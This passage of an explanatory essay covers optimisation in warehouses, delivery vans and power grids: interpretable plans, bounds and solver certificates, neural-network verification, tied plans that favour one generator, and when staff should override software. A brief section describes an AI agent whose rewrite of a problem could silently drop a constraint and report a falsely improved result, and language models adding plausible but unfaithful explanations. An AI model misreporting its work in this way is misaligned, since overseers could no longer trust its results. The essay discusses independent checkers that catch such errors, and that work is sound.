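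Because of that simplicity, the old algorithm missed chances to collect several items in one trip. Suppose a pod is already on its way with an item due at five o'clock, and also holds one due at seven. If the seven o'clock order had not made the list, the old algorithm could not use the trip to collect both. The new algorithm chooses orders and pods together, so workers take more items from each pod. Written out in full, the problem has about 3.8 million variables and 7.6 million constraints. The software solves it approximately in four phases and starts again about once a minute.

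In live operation, the distance robots travelled per item fell by 62 per cent, and Amazon needed 31 per cent fewer robots. Allgor and colleagues, who all worked for Amazon, put the savings on robots at half a billion dollars between 2017 and 2020. These figures roughly measure the efficiency lost by using a simple picking rule, not by keeping tidy shelves, because the shelves were equally mixed before and after. The size of the loss depends on the measure, since under the old rule robots travelled about 163 per cent farther per item, but Amazon needed only about 45 per cent more of them. Both percentages are too high if there is a better simple rule, such as taking orders by due time but adding any others that the arriving pods can serve.

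Amazon still kept some of the system simple. The researchers had also designed a new method for assigning pods to workstations, but the company stayed with the old one. Its technology teams argued that the new picking algorithm already delivered much of the benefit and that replacing both methods at once was risky. Managers also decided for themselves how many minutes of picking the software plans at a time. A longer plan lets robots make fuller trips, but orders with several items then wait longer on a wall of shelves that can run out of room. Business teams chose the setting from a curve showing this trade-off.

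Amazon's robotic centres store 40 per cent more stock than its other centres, but according to Quartz both kinds use random storage, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of disorder either. The later gains Barnhart and colleagues report, and those Amazon claims for DeepFleet, also come from comparing one complicated system with another. To measure how much efficiency it loses by keeping shelves tidy, a company would have to compare tidy and scattered storage using the same orders, staff and robots.

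### Whether efficient systems look messy

The entrepreneur Florent Crivello writes that "efficiency tends to look messy, and good looks tend to be inefficient" in *The Efficiency-Destroying Magic of Tidying Up*, an essay that builds on Scott's work. He argues that complex systems respond to a thousand factors pulling in different directions, and the combined result looks untidy even if each factor is simple. He points to objects designed by algorithms, which often look irregular, as living things do.

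Square packing gives this mixed support. In Friedman's tables, which run up to 100 squares, a plain grid is the best known packing for 64 of the 100 numbers. The disorderly packings get the attention because they are surprising. The practical case for disorder is also weaker in large boxes. In a box of side 1,000.5, a grid leaves only about 0.1 per cent of the area empty. Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham showed in 1975 that tilted squares can waste much less than a grid in large boxes, but in this box they could recover at most that 0.1 per cent.

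This puzzle has only one kind of object and one requirement, though, and Crivello's reasoning is about systems with many. A warehouse plan is a better test, and he seems to be right that the best one usually looks messy. But that may be mostly because messy plans far outnumber tidy ones. A shelf of a thousand items can be ordered in 1,000! ways, and a person would call only a handful of them tidy. Unless the objective favours tidiness, the best order will probably look messy, and so will the worst. In Yuan and colleagues' simulation, the policy that put each product in one random zone had the worst results. A manager can therefore learn very little about a floor's efficiency from seeing that it is messy.

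Crivello, who does not claim that all disorder is good, suggests asking before tidying up how much information the present arrangement holds, how long the system has had to settle, and whether the complaints come from insiders or outsiders. These are sensible questions, although his example of a system that has had time to settle is a crystal, which is highly ordered. His question about complaints also suggests taking Gallino and Batt's pickers seriously, since they are insiders and the crowded racks do slow them down.

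David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, argues that a city built by a superintelligent designer would be a bad one if its residents couldn't understand it, because cities exist for the people who live in them, and those people need to find their way around and know what to expect. If he is right, the designer's objective should include making the city easy to understand. A calculation that leaves this out will overstate the disadvantages of an orderly layout, because it includes the longer roads but not the hours people would otherwise spend lost.

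Manheim's argument is compatible with much of what Crivello says, since the two have different people in mind. Crivello objects to zoning that separates homes from shops so that a planner's map looks neat, and a street that mixes them can be clear to its residents. In a warehouse, Manheim's argument applies to whatever people still have to work out for themselves. A picker can follow a screen to the right rack without understanding the layout of the floor, but still has to find the bikini on that rack.

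### Choosing the simplest plan that is good enough

Managers can limit how much extra cost they will accept for a plan that people can follow. They first run the optimiser and record the cost, B, of the best plan it finds. Then they choose a tolerance ε, such as 0.02 for two per cent, and look for the simplest plan that costs no more than (1 + ε)B. In symbols, if f(p) is the cost of plan p and C(p) measures how complicated it is, the task is to minimise C(p) subject to f(p) ≤ (1 + ε)B. The tolerance applies only to cost, so a simpler plan may use a little more fuel but must still meet all the original constraints, such as drivers' legal rest periods.

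With 11 squares, a tolerance of 5 per cent allows a side of up to 4.071, so the simplest acceptable packing is straight rows in a box of side 4. A tolerance of 1 per cent rules out straight rows but allows the packing with 45° tilts. Of the three packings, only Trump's meets a tolerance of 0.1 per cent.

Choosing C is the difficult part, because people have to decide what makes a plan complicated. A dispatcher might count the changes from yesterday's plan, whereas a driver might count turns off the usual route. Yuan and colleagues' results raise the same problem. At a tolerance of one percentage point of unmet demand, a warehouse could keep each product in a single zone, as long as it assigned the product to the zone with the lowest expected workload. Products would then be easy to find, but whoever assigns the zones would need to know the demand for every product. The ring doesn't require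 that knowledge, but it puts each product in two places.

*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) applies a similar method to models that make predictions. It fixes an acceptable level of error and finds the most interpretable model that achieves it, then repeats this at other levels to draw a curve showing how much interpretability is lost for each gain in accuracy. Its measure of interpretability can include the steps by which a person might build up the model, as well as the finished model, and the paper shows how the curve changes when those steps receive more or less weight. One of its examples, a much smaller problem than organising a warehouse, uses decision trees with at most two levels of questions on a simplified version of a standard data set about iris flowers.

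Even a simple plan can be hard to follow if tomorrow's is completely different. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, see this as one reason why staff reject optimised plans. They propose optimising a rule that people can read and use every day. The rule is a decision tree, in which people answer a few questions about the circumstances to reach a ready-made plan.

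Dispatchers at a depot might ask only whether it snowed, and use route A on clear mornings and route B on snowy ones. Suppose the best possible route for each of two clear and two snowy mornings would have taken 60, 62, 90 and 94 minutes, or 306 in total. If routes A and B take 60, 65, 90 and 97 minutes on those mornings, the total is 312, so the rule adds about 2 per cent to the driving time. The optimiser chooses the question and both routes to make this total as small as possible. More questions would reduce the added time but make the rule harder to remember.

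Goerigk and Hartisch tested their framework on random and real-world data and conclude that the costs of interpretability "can be very small". That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they usually are. A small tree should work well when days fall into a few types and one plan can serve many days. A warehouse with thousands of new orders a day can't reuse a complete list of picks, so a tree that ends in fixed plans would be useless there.

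A rule can be more flexible if it settles only part of the plan. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues, 2024) uses rules that specify features a plan should have and leave the decision-maker to choose the rest. It reports better solutions than the earlier trees gave. On snowy mornings, for instance, the depot's rule might require only that vans use the ring road. A warehouse's rule might assign the bestsellers to particular zones and leave the individual picks to the software. People could then predict the general pattern but not the details.

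Rules of this kind can also fail when the data are slightly wrong. If a tree switches plans at 500 parcels, a miscount of two can send the depot to the wrong plan. *Towards Robust Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) therefore looks for trees that still give good results when their input measurements are slightly off. A depot could get some of this protection by choosing two plans that both work tolerably well near the threshold, even if neither is the best for its side of the threshold.

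## Checking and questioning a plan no one can follow

Sometimes no simple plan is good enough, and an overseer has to decide whether to accept a plan that nobody can follow. They can still check whether it obeys the rules, how far it could be from the best possible plan, and whether it would survive likely disruptions. They can also ask about particular choices, such as why the plan leaves out an urgent order. The answers can help them understand some of the plan, usually one choice at a time.

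### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose a van can carry 10 units of weight, and a depot has four parcels to choose from:

| Parcel | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 6 |
| D | 50 | 3 |

The dispatcher wants the most valuable load that fits, and the software proposes B and D, worth 90. Checking that they fit takes one addition, 4 + 3 = 7. Finding the best load is harder. Each parcel either goes or stays, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible loads, and every extra parcel doubles the number. With 50 parcels there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ loads, and a program trying a million a second would need more than 35 years. Checking whether a given load fits would still take at most 49 additions. Good optimisers avoid trying every load, but nobody knows a method that is fast on all problems of this kind.

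Checking that no better load exists is much harder. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) separates two parts of the claim that a plan is optimal, namely that a plan this good exists and that no better one does. The plan itself proves the first part, but the second covers every other possible plan, including those nobody has looked at. In automated planning, where software looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, people routinely use separate programs to check that a plan works. But certifying that it is the best plan is "still in its infancy", according to *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025).

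### Constraints, bounds and disturbances

It makes sense to check the constraints first, because a plan that breaks a legal or physical limit is unacceptable however cheap it is. The checking program should read the original rules and data, not the optimiser's copy, so that a mistake in that copy doesn't affect both the plan and the check. The number of constraints is rarely a problem. Barnhart and colleagues' full-size warehouse model has 120.5 million, but most are short sums that a computer can check quickly.

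The next check uses a bound, which is a proven limit on how good any plan could be. Imagine that the depot has to pay rent of 5 for each unit of weight it puts in the van. After rent, B is worth 40 − 20 = 20 and D is worth 50 − 15 = 35. C only breaks even, and A loses 15. No load can therefore earn more than 55 after rent. The rent itself can't exceed 50, because the van holds only 10 units. If vᵢ and wᵢ are the value and weight of parcel i, then for any load that fits

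Σvᵢ = Σ(vᵢ − 5wᵢ) + 5Σwᵢ ≤ 55 + 50 = 105.

The plan worth 90 is therefore within 15 of the best, and the dispatcher can confirm this without looking at any other load. Any rent of zero or more gives a valid bound, so the dispatcher doesn't need to trust the program that suggested the rent. A poor choice only makes the bound higher and so less useful. A rent of 4 or 6 gives 108, while 5 gives the lowest bound this method can produce.

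A gap of 15 may only mean that the bound is too generous, as it is here, so it does not prove that a better plan exists.

Warehouse researchers often have no bound at all. Lorenz, Otto and Gendreau (2024) point out in *Picking Operations in Warehouses with Dynamically Arriving Orders* that researchers usually compare new picking policies with simple ones, so the distance from the optimum is generally unknown. They study a policy that makes a new plan whenever an order arrives, and compare it with an imaginary planner who knows all future orders. In their example, with four orders and a picker pushing a cart, picking takes 88 units of time under the all-knowing planner, 90 under the policy, and 100 under a version that can change the plan only when the picker is back at the depot. They also prove that in large cases the policy never takes much more than twice as long as the all-knowing planner.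 A manager may find that guarantee too weak, but in experiments with typical warehouses the policy came close to the optimum.

A plan can pass both checks and still fail if a parcel is heavier than its label says. Suppose true weights can be up to 20 per cent above the labelled ones. B and D would weigh at most 8.4 and still fit, but B and C, which weigh exactly 10 on paper, could weigh 12. Grid operators run much larger tests of this kind. *Energy System Digitization in the Era of AI* (2022) describes how planners simulate the grid in possible future scenarios, while control centres run a similar analysis on the latest measurements. A common test simulates the loss of one line or power station at a time to see whether the grid would still work without it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) proposes a system in which software suggests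 ways to reroute power, and the operator can simulate each option before confirming one for the live grid.

Simulations cover only the cases that somebody runs. If n independent random trials all succeed, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.06 per cent for 5,000 trials. This bound holds only if the trials resemble real conditions, and it does not limit how bad a rare failure could be.

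### Proofs that a simpler program can check

Optimisers contain bugs, like other software. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a solver for problems with whole-number decisions, acknowledges that nobody can currently prove such a complex program correct. The solver can instead output a certificate, which is a proof of its result that a much simpler program can check. The overseer then has to trust the checker but not the optimiser.

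A certificate can prove that 90 is the best possible value for the van. It splits all loads into those without C and those with it. For loads without C, a rent of 2 per unit gives a bound of 20 + 32 + 44 = 96. Every value is a multiple of 10, so none of these loads can be worth more than 90. Loads with C start at 30 and have 4 units of space left. A rent of 10 per unit on that space gives a bound of 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. Somebody had to find the split and the two rents, but checking them takes a minute.

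SCIP's certificates use the same kinds of steps: combining inequalities, rounding, and dividing the problem into cases. Each file also contains the exact problem, the solution and the claimed bounds.

Certificates are slow to produce partly because most optimisers round numbers as they calculate, and the small errors this introduces can lead to a false claim. SCIP has an exact mode that prevents this, but it is currently about ten times slower than the default. When the developers ran a standard set of problems three times each, with a limit of two hours, the exact mode solved the problem in 161 runs and the default in 342. The certificate doesn't cover presolving, when the solver simplifies the problem before searching. SCIP separately certifies that the final plan meets the original problem's constraints, so a presolving error couldn't hide a broken constraint but could make the solver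 miss a better plan.

Solvers do make such errors. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that certificates exposed nine cases, across four problems, in which Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, had wrongly reported solutions as optimal. They also exposed four wrong results from SCIP's exact mode, which suggests that results still need checking even when the solver uses exact arithmetic.

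Checking a certificate is often quicker than solving the problem. For 49 benchmark problems in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023), solving with certificates took about 914 seconds on average and checking took 40. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) certified one case of a mathematical conjecture. Producing certificates more than doubled the solving time, to nearly eleven and a half hours of computing. Checking the resulting 14 gigabytes took 33 minutes.

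But checking can also be slower than solving. In the work that caught Gurobi's errors, the median certificate took almost six times as long to check as the problem took to solve. In *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024), which covers the presolving stage for one class of problems, checking the certificates took 15 to 22 times as long as producing them. Researchers often call checking efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the certificate's size, but a checker that meets that standard can still take hours. Certificates therefore suit day-ahead plans, or audits of a sample of past decisions, better than a dispatch that expires in five minutes.

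They have another use now that AI agents rewrite optimisation problems to make them easier to solve. An agent that accidentally deleted the van's weight limit would make the problem trivial and report a load worth 130, which could pass for an improvement without an independent check. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, present a checker for these rewrites. It accepts a new version only with a proof that every acceptable plan in either version can be converted into an acceptable plan in the other that is at least as good. An agent could delete parcel A from the van problem, because for every load that includes A there is a better one without it. Deleting the weight limit would fail the check, because the original problem has no acceptable load worth 130.

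Bai and colleagues certified an AI-written version of each of the 240 problems in a standard collection, the largest of which has 1.4 million variables. The median check took 0.3 seconds and 95 per cent took about ten seconds or less, not counting the time to write the certificate or read in the problems. In a separate test, the checker rejected all 12,544 faulty certificates. However, the full warehouse model has about 16 times as many variables as the largest of these problems.

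An overseer also needs to know exactly what a certificate proves. *KAYROS* (2026) describes vehicle-routing software whose certificates state in one sentence that the solution is optimal, subject to certain numerical tolerances and to a shortcut in the search. The developers had reason to be careful, because an arithmetic error in the software had previously caused it to certify more than it had proved.

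### Checking neural networks in power systems

A neural network can learn to imitate an optimiser and produce a plan for a power grid in milliseconds. To verify the network itself, engineers must prove that its plans stay within a limit for every input in some range, such as every combination of demands between 60 and 100 per cent of normal. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-complete even for a common, simple type of network, which means no known method solves every case quickly. It also reports that engineers have been slow to adopt neural networks in safety-critical settings such as power grids.

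Verification tools usually work with ranges. As *Verified SHAP* (2026) explains, the simplest method starts with a range for each input and works out the possible range after each layer of the network. The calculated range always contains the true one but can be far too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0.6 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two ranges separately gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4. Better tools keep track of some of the ways values depend on each other and divide the inputs into cases. They continue until they prove that the output stays within a given limit, find an input that breaks the limit, or run out of time.

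Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, apply such tools to simulated grids with between 57 and 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They trained some of the networks in the usual way and others with an added penalty for the worst violations that the tools could not rule out. For the 793-bus grid, one type of network predicts the voltage at every bus, and its results show how far tests and proofs can differ:

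| Training | Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.01 | 53 |
| With penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The figures are multiples of the normal voltage. The tests missed any cases worse than those they sampled, and the proven limits may be far above anything the network would do. Giraud and colleagues attribute the largest values to loose ranges and to time limits on the tools. An engineer knows only that the second network's worst violation is between 0.05 and 0.35. A violation of 0.35 would be serious, and Giraud and colleagues agree that the proven limit might have to come down before operators use such networks widely.

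The results were better on the 57-bus grid, where the researchers proved that no line would exceed its limit. However, these networks have only three hidden layers of at most 250 neurons each, which makes them far smaller than the DeepFleet models that Amazon trained for its warehouses. On the 793-bus grid, the penalty added to keep the networks within their limits also reduced the average match between power supplied and power demanded at individual locations, from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent.

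It may be easier to check each plan than to verify the network that makes it. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses one network to propose how much each power station should generate and another to propose charges that give a lower bound on the cost of any workable plan. The software accepts the plan if its cost is within a chosen tolerance of that bound, and otherwise runs a conventional solver. A poor prediction from either network can't create a false guarantee, because it only widens the gap between the cost and the bound, which makes the software more likely to run the solver.

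The largest test grid has 9,241 buses and 1,445 generators. The conventional solver took about 12 minutes to process 240,000 demand scenarios. The combined system was about 925 times faster while guaranteeing costs within 1 per cent of the optimum, but only 64 times faster when the same trained networks were held to a tolerance of 0.5 per cent. Training took 70 minutes, about six times as long as the solver took for the whole batch, so the approach saves time only if engineers reuse the trained networks.

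Klamkin and colleagues had an easier problem than Giraud and colleagues because they used a simplified, linear description of the grid. Good bounds are harder to find for the full alternating-current equations that Giraud and colleagues used. Where a good bound is available, though, an overseer has little reason to verify the whole network instead, since the operator needs assurance only about the plans the network actually produces.

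### What the checks miss

All these methods compare a plan with a written problem, and the written problem can be wrong. If D contains frozen food and the van has no refrigeration, the plan to load B and D still passes every check, because nobody wrote a constraint about temperature. If the depot measures value by revenue, the optimiser may leave C behind day after day while its recipient waits. The proof that 90 is the best possible value would still be correct, but the depot should have been maximising something else.

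The data can also be out of date. If a customer cancelled B an hour ago, the certificate proves that the van has the best load for a list of orders that still includes B. Even accurate data can lose precision when someone types it into the file. Bai and colleagues' checker treats 0.333 as exactly 333/1000, although the engineer who typed it may have meant one third.

More computing doesn't solve these problems, but people can look for them in other ways. They can compare the time stamp on the data with the time of the plan, or run the optimiser on last month's orders and show the results to drivers and pickers, who are more likely than a programmer to notice a missing constraint. They can also write down a few plans everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as frozen food in an unrefrigerated van, and see whether the checking program rejects them. These checks don't prove that the list of constraints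 is complete.

### When equally good plans treat people differently

A plan can have the right objective, current data and a complete set of constraints, and still favour one party for no good reason. This happens when several plans meet the objective equally well. The best-documented case is electricity unit commitment, in which a market operator decides which power stations to start and when.

Suppose a town needs 140 megawatts for ten hours. A plant that is already running can supply it all at 30 dollars per megawatt-hour. Two identical plants, North and South, can each supply 100 megawatts at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, but each costs 5,000 dollars to start. Starting one of them saves 10,000 dollars in running costs, which is more than the cost of starting it. Starting the other as well would save only another 4,000 dollars, which is less. The best plan is therefore to start exactly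 one, and the total cost is 37,000 dollars whichever it is.

The choice matters to the owners. The running plant supplies the last 40 megawatts and sets the market price at 30 dollars per megawatt-hour. Whichever new plant starts therefore earns 10 dollars on each of 1,000 megawatt-hours, which leaves 5,000 dollars after its starting cost. The other earns nothing. Both plans satisfy every constraint and match the bound exactly, so the software might choose North only because it comes first in the input file. If it did so every day for a year, South's owner would miss out on about 1.8 million dollars.

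Near-ties have the same effect and are probably more common, because solvers often stop when a plan is within a set tolerance of the bound. In a market with daily costs of 10 million dollars, a tolerance of 0.1 per cent allows differences of 10,000 dollars, twice the profit at stake here. In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2008), Ramteen Sioshansi, Richard O'Neill and Shmuel Oren found that plans with almost the same total cost could give individual generators quite different profits. Newer solvers get closer to the optimum, but the problem remains unless they reach it exactly, and even then plans can tie.

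An overseer can test for arbitrary choices by shuffling the order of the plants in the input file and running the optimiser again. If North and South change places in the plan, the cost did not determine the choice. The operator can then adopt a public rule for these cases, such as a random draw or taking turns. It could also add a second stage of optimisation to look for the fairest plan within the tolerance, as in the search for the simplest plan that is good enough. People would have to agree on what counts as fair, and owners might change their bids to exploit the rule.

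### Asking why

The mathematics that produced the bounds can also help people question a plan. The rent of 5 in the van example is also a shadow price, an estimate of how much the objective would improve if a constraint were one unit looser. In a power grid, a high shadow price on a transmission line indicates that extra capacity there would save a lot of money. These estimates are accurate for small changes because power stations can usually adjust their output smoothly once they are running. Electricity markets use shadow prices to set the price of power.

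Shadow prices are less reliable when decisions are all or nothing. Based on the shadow price, an eleventh unit of space in the van should add 5, but the best load is still worth 90 because no extra parcel fits. With 12 units, the van can carry A, B and D, worth 100, and with 13 it can carry B, C and D, worth 120. The three extra units add 30, twice what the shadow price suggests. A manager relying on it could buy a slightly larger van and gain nothing, or turn down one large enough to be worth buying.

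People may also ask why no plan is possible. If a customer insists that all four parcels go today, the software can look for the smallest set of requirements that conflict. Here the set is that A goes, C goes and the van carries at most 10 units, since A and C together weigh 11. The dispatcher can understand this at once and ask the customer which parcel can wait. But leaving out A isn't enough, because B, C and D together weigh 13, which is also over the limit. Finding the smallest set can be slow, so solvers often look for a set of conflicting requirements that would no longer conflict if any one of them were dropped. Such a set may still contain dozens of requirements, far more than people can consider together.

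Staff probably ask most often why the plan doesn't do something they expected. To answer, the software can add the expected choice as a constraint and solve the problem again. If the dispatcher asks why C isn't on the van, the software finds that the best load with C is C and D, worth 80, which is 10 less than the planned load. A warehouse supervisor who asks why order 412 isn't at workstation 8 might learn that sending it there would mean two fewer picks in the next fifteen minutes. The supervisor then knows the size of the loss, but not which of the thousands of other pods and orders caused it.

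The new plan may also be better than the original. Large optimisers often stop before they reach the optimum, and a question can push the search into an area it had missed. Lesh, Marks and colleagues (2005) report a similar effect in *New Heuristic and Interactive Approaches to 2D Rectangular Strip Packing*, where people guiding a packing program got 1 per cent closer to the optimum in about 20 minutes than the program did alone in two hours.

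Most dispatchers can't write constraints in mathematical form, so developers have begun using language models to translate for them. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes a system in which engineers type requests in ordinary language and a model turns them into commands for grid-analysis software. The model receives a list of permitted commands, with rules for valid settings. Rules like these can catch an invalid command, but they can't catch a valid command that runs a different analysis from the one the engineer requested.

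A dispatcher who asks "Why isn't C on the van?" may be asking what would happen if C had to go and anything else could change. The answer is that the plan would get worse by 10. The dispatcher may instead be asking why C can't go along with B and D, and the answer is that the three don't fit. Both answers are correct, but a dispatcher who gets the second may wrongly conclude that C can't go at all. The software should therefore show its interpretation in plain words, such as "C must go, and B and D may stay behind", before it gives the answer.

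### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the plan, and plausible if it sounds convincing. It can be one without the other. A language model might explain that the van carries B and D because they are the two most valuable parcels, or because they have the highest value per unit of weight. The parcels do have both properties, and either explanation would satisfy most dispatchers, but neither describes how the optimiser chose the load.

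Changing the data shows that neither rule always finds the best load. If D weighed 7 instead of 3, loading the most valuable parcels first would select D and leave no room for anything else. That load would be worth 50, while the best load, B and C, would be worth 70. If D still weighed 3 but C were worth 55 instead of 30, loading by value per unit of weight would select D and B, worth 90, although C and D would fit and be worth 105. A dispatcher who believed that either rule explained the plan would sometimes predict the wrong load.

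The answer that including C would cost 10 is faithful, because it comes from solving the same problem with one change. But it is narrow, and people may prefer a fluent story that seems to explain everything. A language model summarising the result can add such a story unprompted. Bai and colleagues' checker therefore ignores an agent's description of its work.

A learned network has no written problem to solve again, so its explanations need different checks. Engineers often use Shapley values, which divide responsibility for a network's output among its inputs. They usually estimate these values, but *Verified SHAP* presents a way to calculate limits that must contain the exact values. This can show that the numbers are right, but a supervisor may want to know something else, such as what the network would do if a conveyor stopped.

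### Evidence for and against the operator's own idea

Decision-support software usually recommends an action, which the operator accepts or rejects. Operators may then accept too readily or dismiss good advice because they can't see the reasons for it. GridOptions, the control-room tool that sets out evidence for and against each option, instead uses an approach called evaluative AI. Its optimiser looks for a varied set of options that do well on several goals, rather than a single best one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this uses the engineer's expertise and reduces both kinds of mistake.

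In this approach, the operator's own hypothesis is one of the options to examine. Suppose the dispatcher thinks that C should go today. The software could show, as evidence in favour, that the recipient has already waited three days. As evidence against, it could show that the best load with C is worth 10 less and leaves one unit of spare space, compared with three for B and D, so a mislabelled parcel is more likely to cause trouble. The dispatcher can weigh this against information the software doesn't have, such as a promise made by telephone. The evidence still has to be faithful, and software that searched only for support for the dispatcher's view would make a mistaken dispatcher more confident.

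A control room uses GridOptions, but that doesn't show that engineers make better decisions with it. There is reason to doubt that they do, given the evidence that requiring explanations often fails to improve oversight. A fair test would give two groups of working engineers the same simulated faults, including some in which the software is wrong. One group would see a single recommendation, and the other would see evidence about several options. Researchers could then compare how often each group caught the errors, how often it rejected good options and how long it took to decide.

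## Deciding when to override the system

A dispatcher who has checked and questioned a plan may still think one of its decisions is wrong. A law or company rule may let the dispatcher override that decision, but they have to judge whether doing so is likely to help.

### A rule for a single override

Suppose that a correct override gains g, a wrong one loses l, and the override has a chance p of being correct. On average it gains pg − (1 − p)l, which is positive only when

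p > l/(g + l).

Suppose the software sends a van over a bridge that the dispatcher suspects is closed. A detour saves 8 minutes if the bridge is closed and wastes 2 if it is open. With g = 8 and l = 2, the dispatcher should order the detour if the chance of a closure is above 2/10, or 20 per cent. Now suppose the software chooses the detour and the dispatcher would prefer the bridge. Crossing saves 2 minutes if the bridge is open and loses 8 if it is closed, so the dispatcher needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that it is open. In both cases, the van should avoid the bridge whenever the chance of a closure is above 20 per cent. It doesn't matter who suggested the route, unless the software has live traffic data. Its choice may then be evidence of whether the bridge is open, and the dispatcher should adjust p for that.

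In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) use a threshold of the same form for a manager deciding whether to hire someone. It depends on the harm from hiring a bad worker and the harm from turning away a good one.

People can easily overestimate p because it is the chance that the override turns out better, not just the chance that the system is wrong. If the software makes a poor choice 30 per cent of the time, and the supervisor's alternative is better in half of those cases, p is only 15 per cent, which is too low to justify an override even for the first van.

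When a mistake could be disastrous, a small suspicion is enough to justify an override. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions pricing software that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. If holding back a wrong price would save £100,000 and delaying a correct one would cost £100, a vendor should hold back any price with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

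### What happened when staff could override

The rule describes when an override should improve results, but people may apply it badly. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested this at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could overrule it and keep them. The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, about 15 per cent of the stores, chosen at random, followed the software and the rest followed the merchants.

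Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, report that the merchants rejected 71.24 per cent of the software's recommendations. Kesavan and Kushwaha report that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones. In most versions of the analysis, the gain per store on a growing product was between two and a half and four times the loss on an older one. Overrides still reduced profitability on average, which suggests that relatively few of the flagged products were growing. The retailer could probably have done better by letting merchants override the software only for growing products than by allowing all overrides or none.

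Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Alibaba Group, where software tells workers which items to put in which box and in what order. Workers deviated from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Sometimes they used a smaller box because they knew that some items fold or compress, which the software didn't take into account. In other cases they couldn't follow the instructions precisely, or didn't want to. According to the Kellogg School's abstract of the study, workers typically switched to a larger box, which took extra time and material.

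The researchers then built an algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. For the packages it targeted, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and average packing time by 4.5 per cent. According to Olin Blog (2021), larger boxes may raise the cost of materials, but the time saved is worth more, and the algorithm could save Alibaba more than 2.6 million dollars a year.

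This experiment covered only switches to larger boxes, so it doesn't show how much Alibaba would gain by telling the software which items fold. The predictions were also far from perfect, since workers under the old algorithm kept the prescribed box for about seven in ten of the targeted packages. The new algorithm presumably gave some of those packages a larger box than they needed.

Shop managers also change the timing of orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* describes managers who delayed ordering when the software recommended it and rushed to order when it didn't. Its 2022 abstract attributes such behaviour to bias, although a manager who knows about a street festival next week might reasonably do the same.

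### Missing information and distrust

Staff who have good reason to override the software usually have information it lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that this is why the car-parts merchants did better on growing products, which have only a short sales history for the software to use. The packers who folded items also had better information, because they could see and handle the goods.

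Another common cause is algorithm aversion, a general preference for human judgement over an algorithm's. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues documented that people tend to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Some distrust is sensible. If the software has just put frozen food in an unrefrigerated van, it will probably do so again until somebody adds the missing constraint. Distrust becomes a problem when one visible mistake leads people to reject advice that is still better than their own judgement. (People can also trust software too much, particularly when they spend long hours monitoring it.)

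In later work, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were less averse to an algorithm if they had some control over its output. A company might therefore let staff make a few harmless adjustments if that makes them more willing to follow the rest of the plan.

Both causes may contribute to a dispute at Amazon, which El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* describes, drawing on a 2026 Business Insider report. Some warehouse managers asked engineers to turn off software that recommends where staff should work. They complained that it took people away after brief dips in package numbers, when the work might pick up again minutes later. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man was much better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67. These are claims that the software lacks information, and Amazon could test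 the first complaint by looking at what happened after each dip. But frustrated managers may also reject good recommendations. Amazon told Business Insider that it was testing the technology at a small number of American sites, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

People may override software less wisely when they can understand it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* reports that, for decisions people saw as highly uncertain, those who used a model they could not interpret accepted more of its recommendations and performed better than those who used an interpretable model of similar quality. The paper links this partly to "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they believe they understand how the algorithm works. A supervisor who can follow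 part of a warehouse plan might make the same mistake and move a pod that looks misplaced, without seeing the three other pods that explain its position.

### Telling the causes apart in a log

A useful override log records what the software recommended, what the person did instead and why, because an overseer can't learn much from the number of overrides alone. The person should give the reason before anybody knows the result. The log should also show who made the change and when the software last made a mistake that staff noticed.

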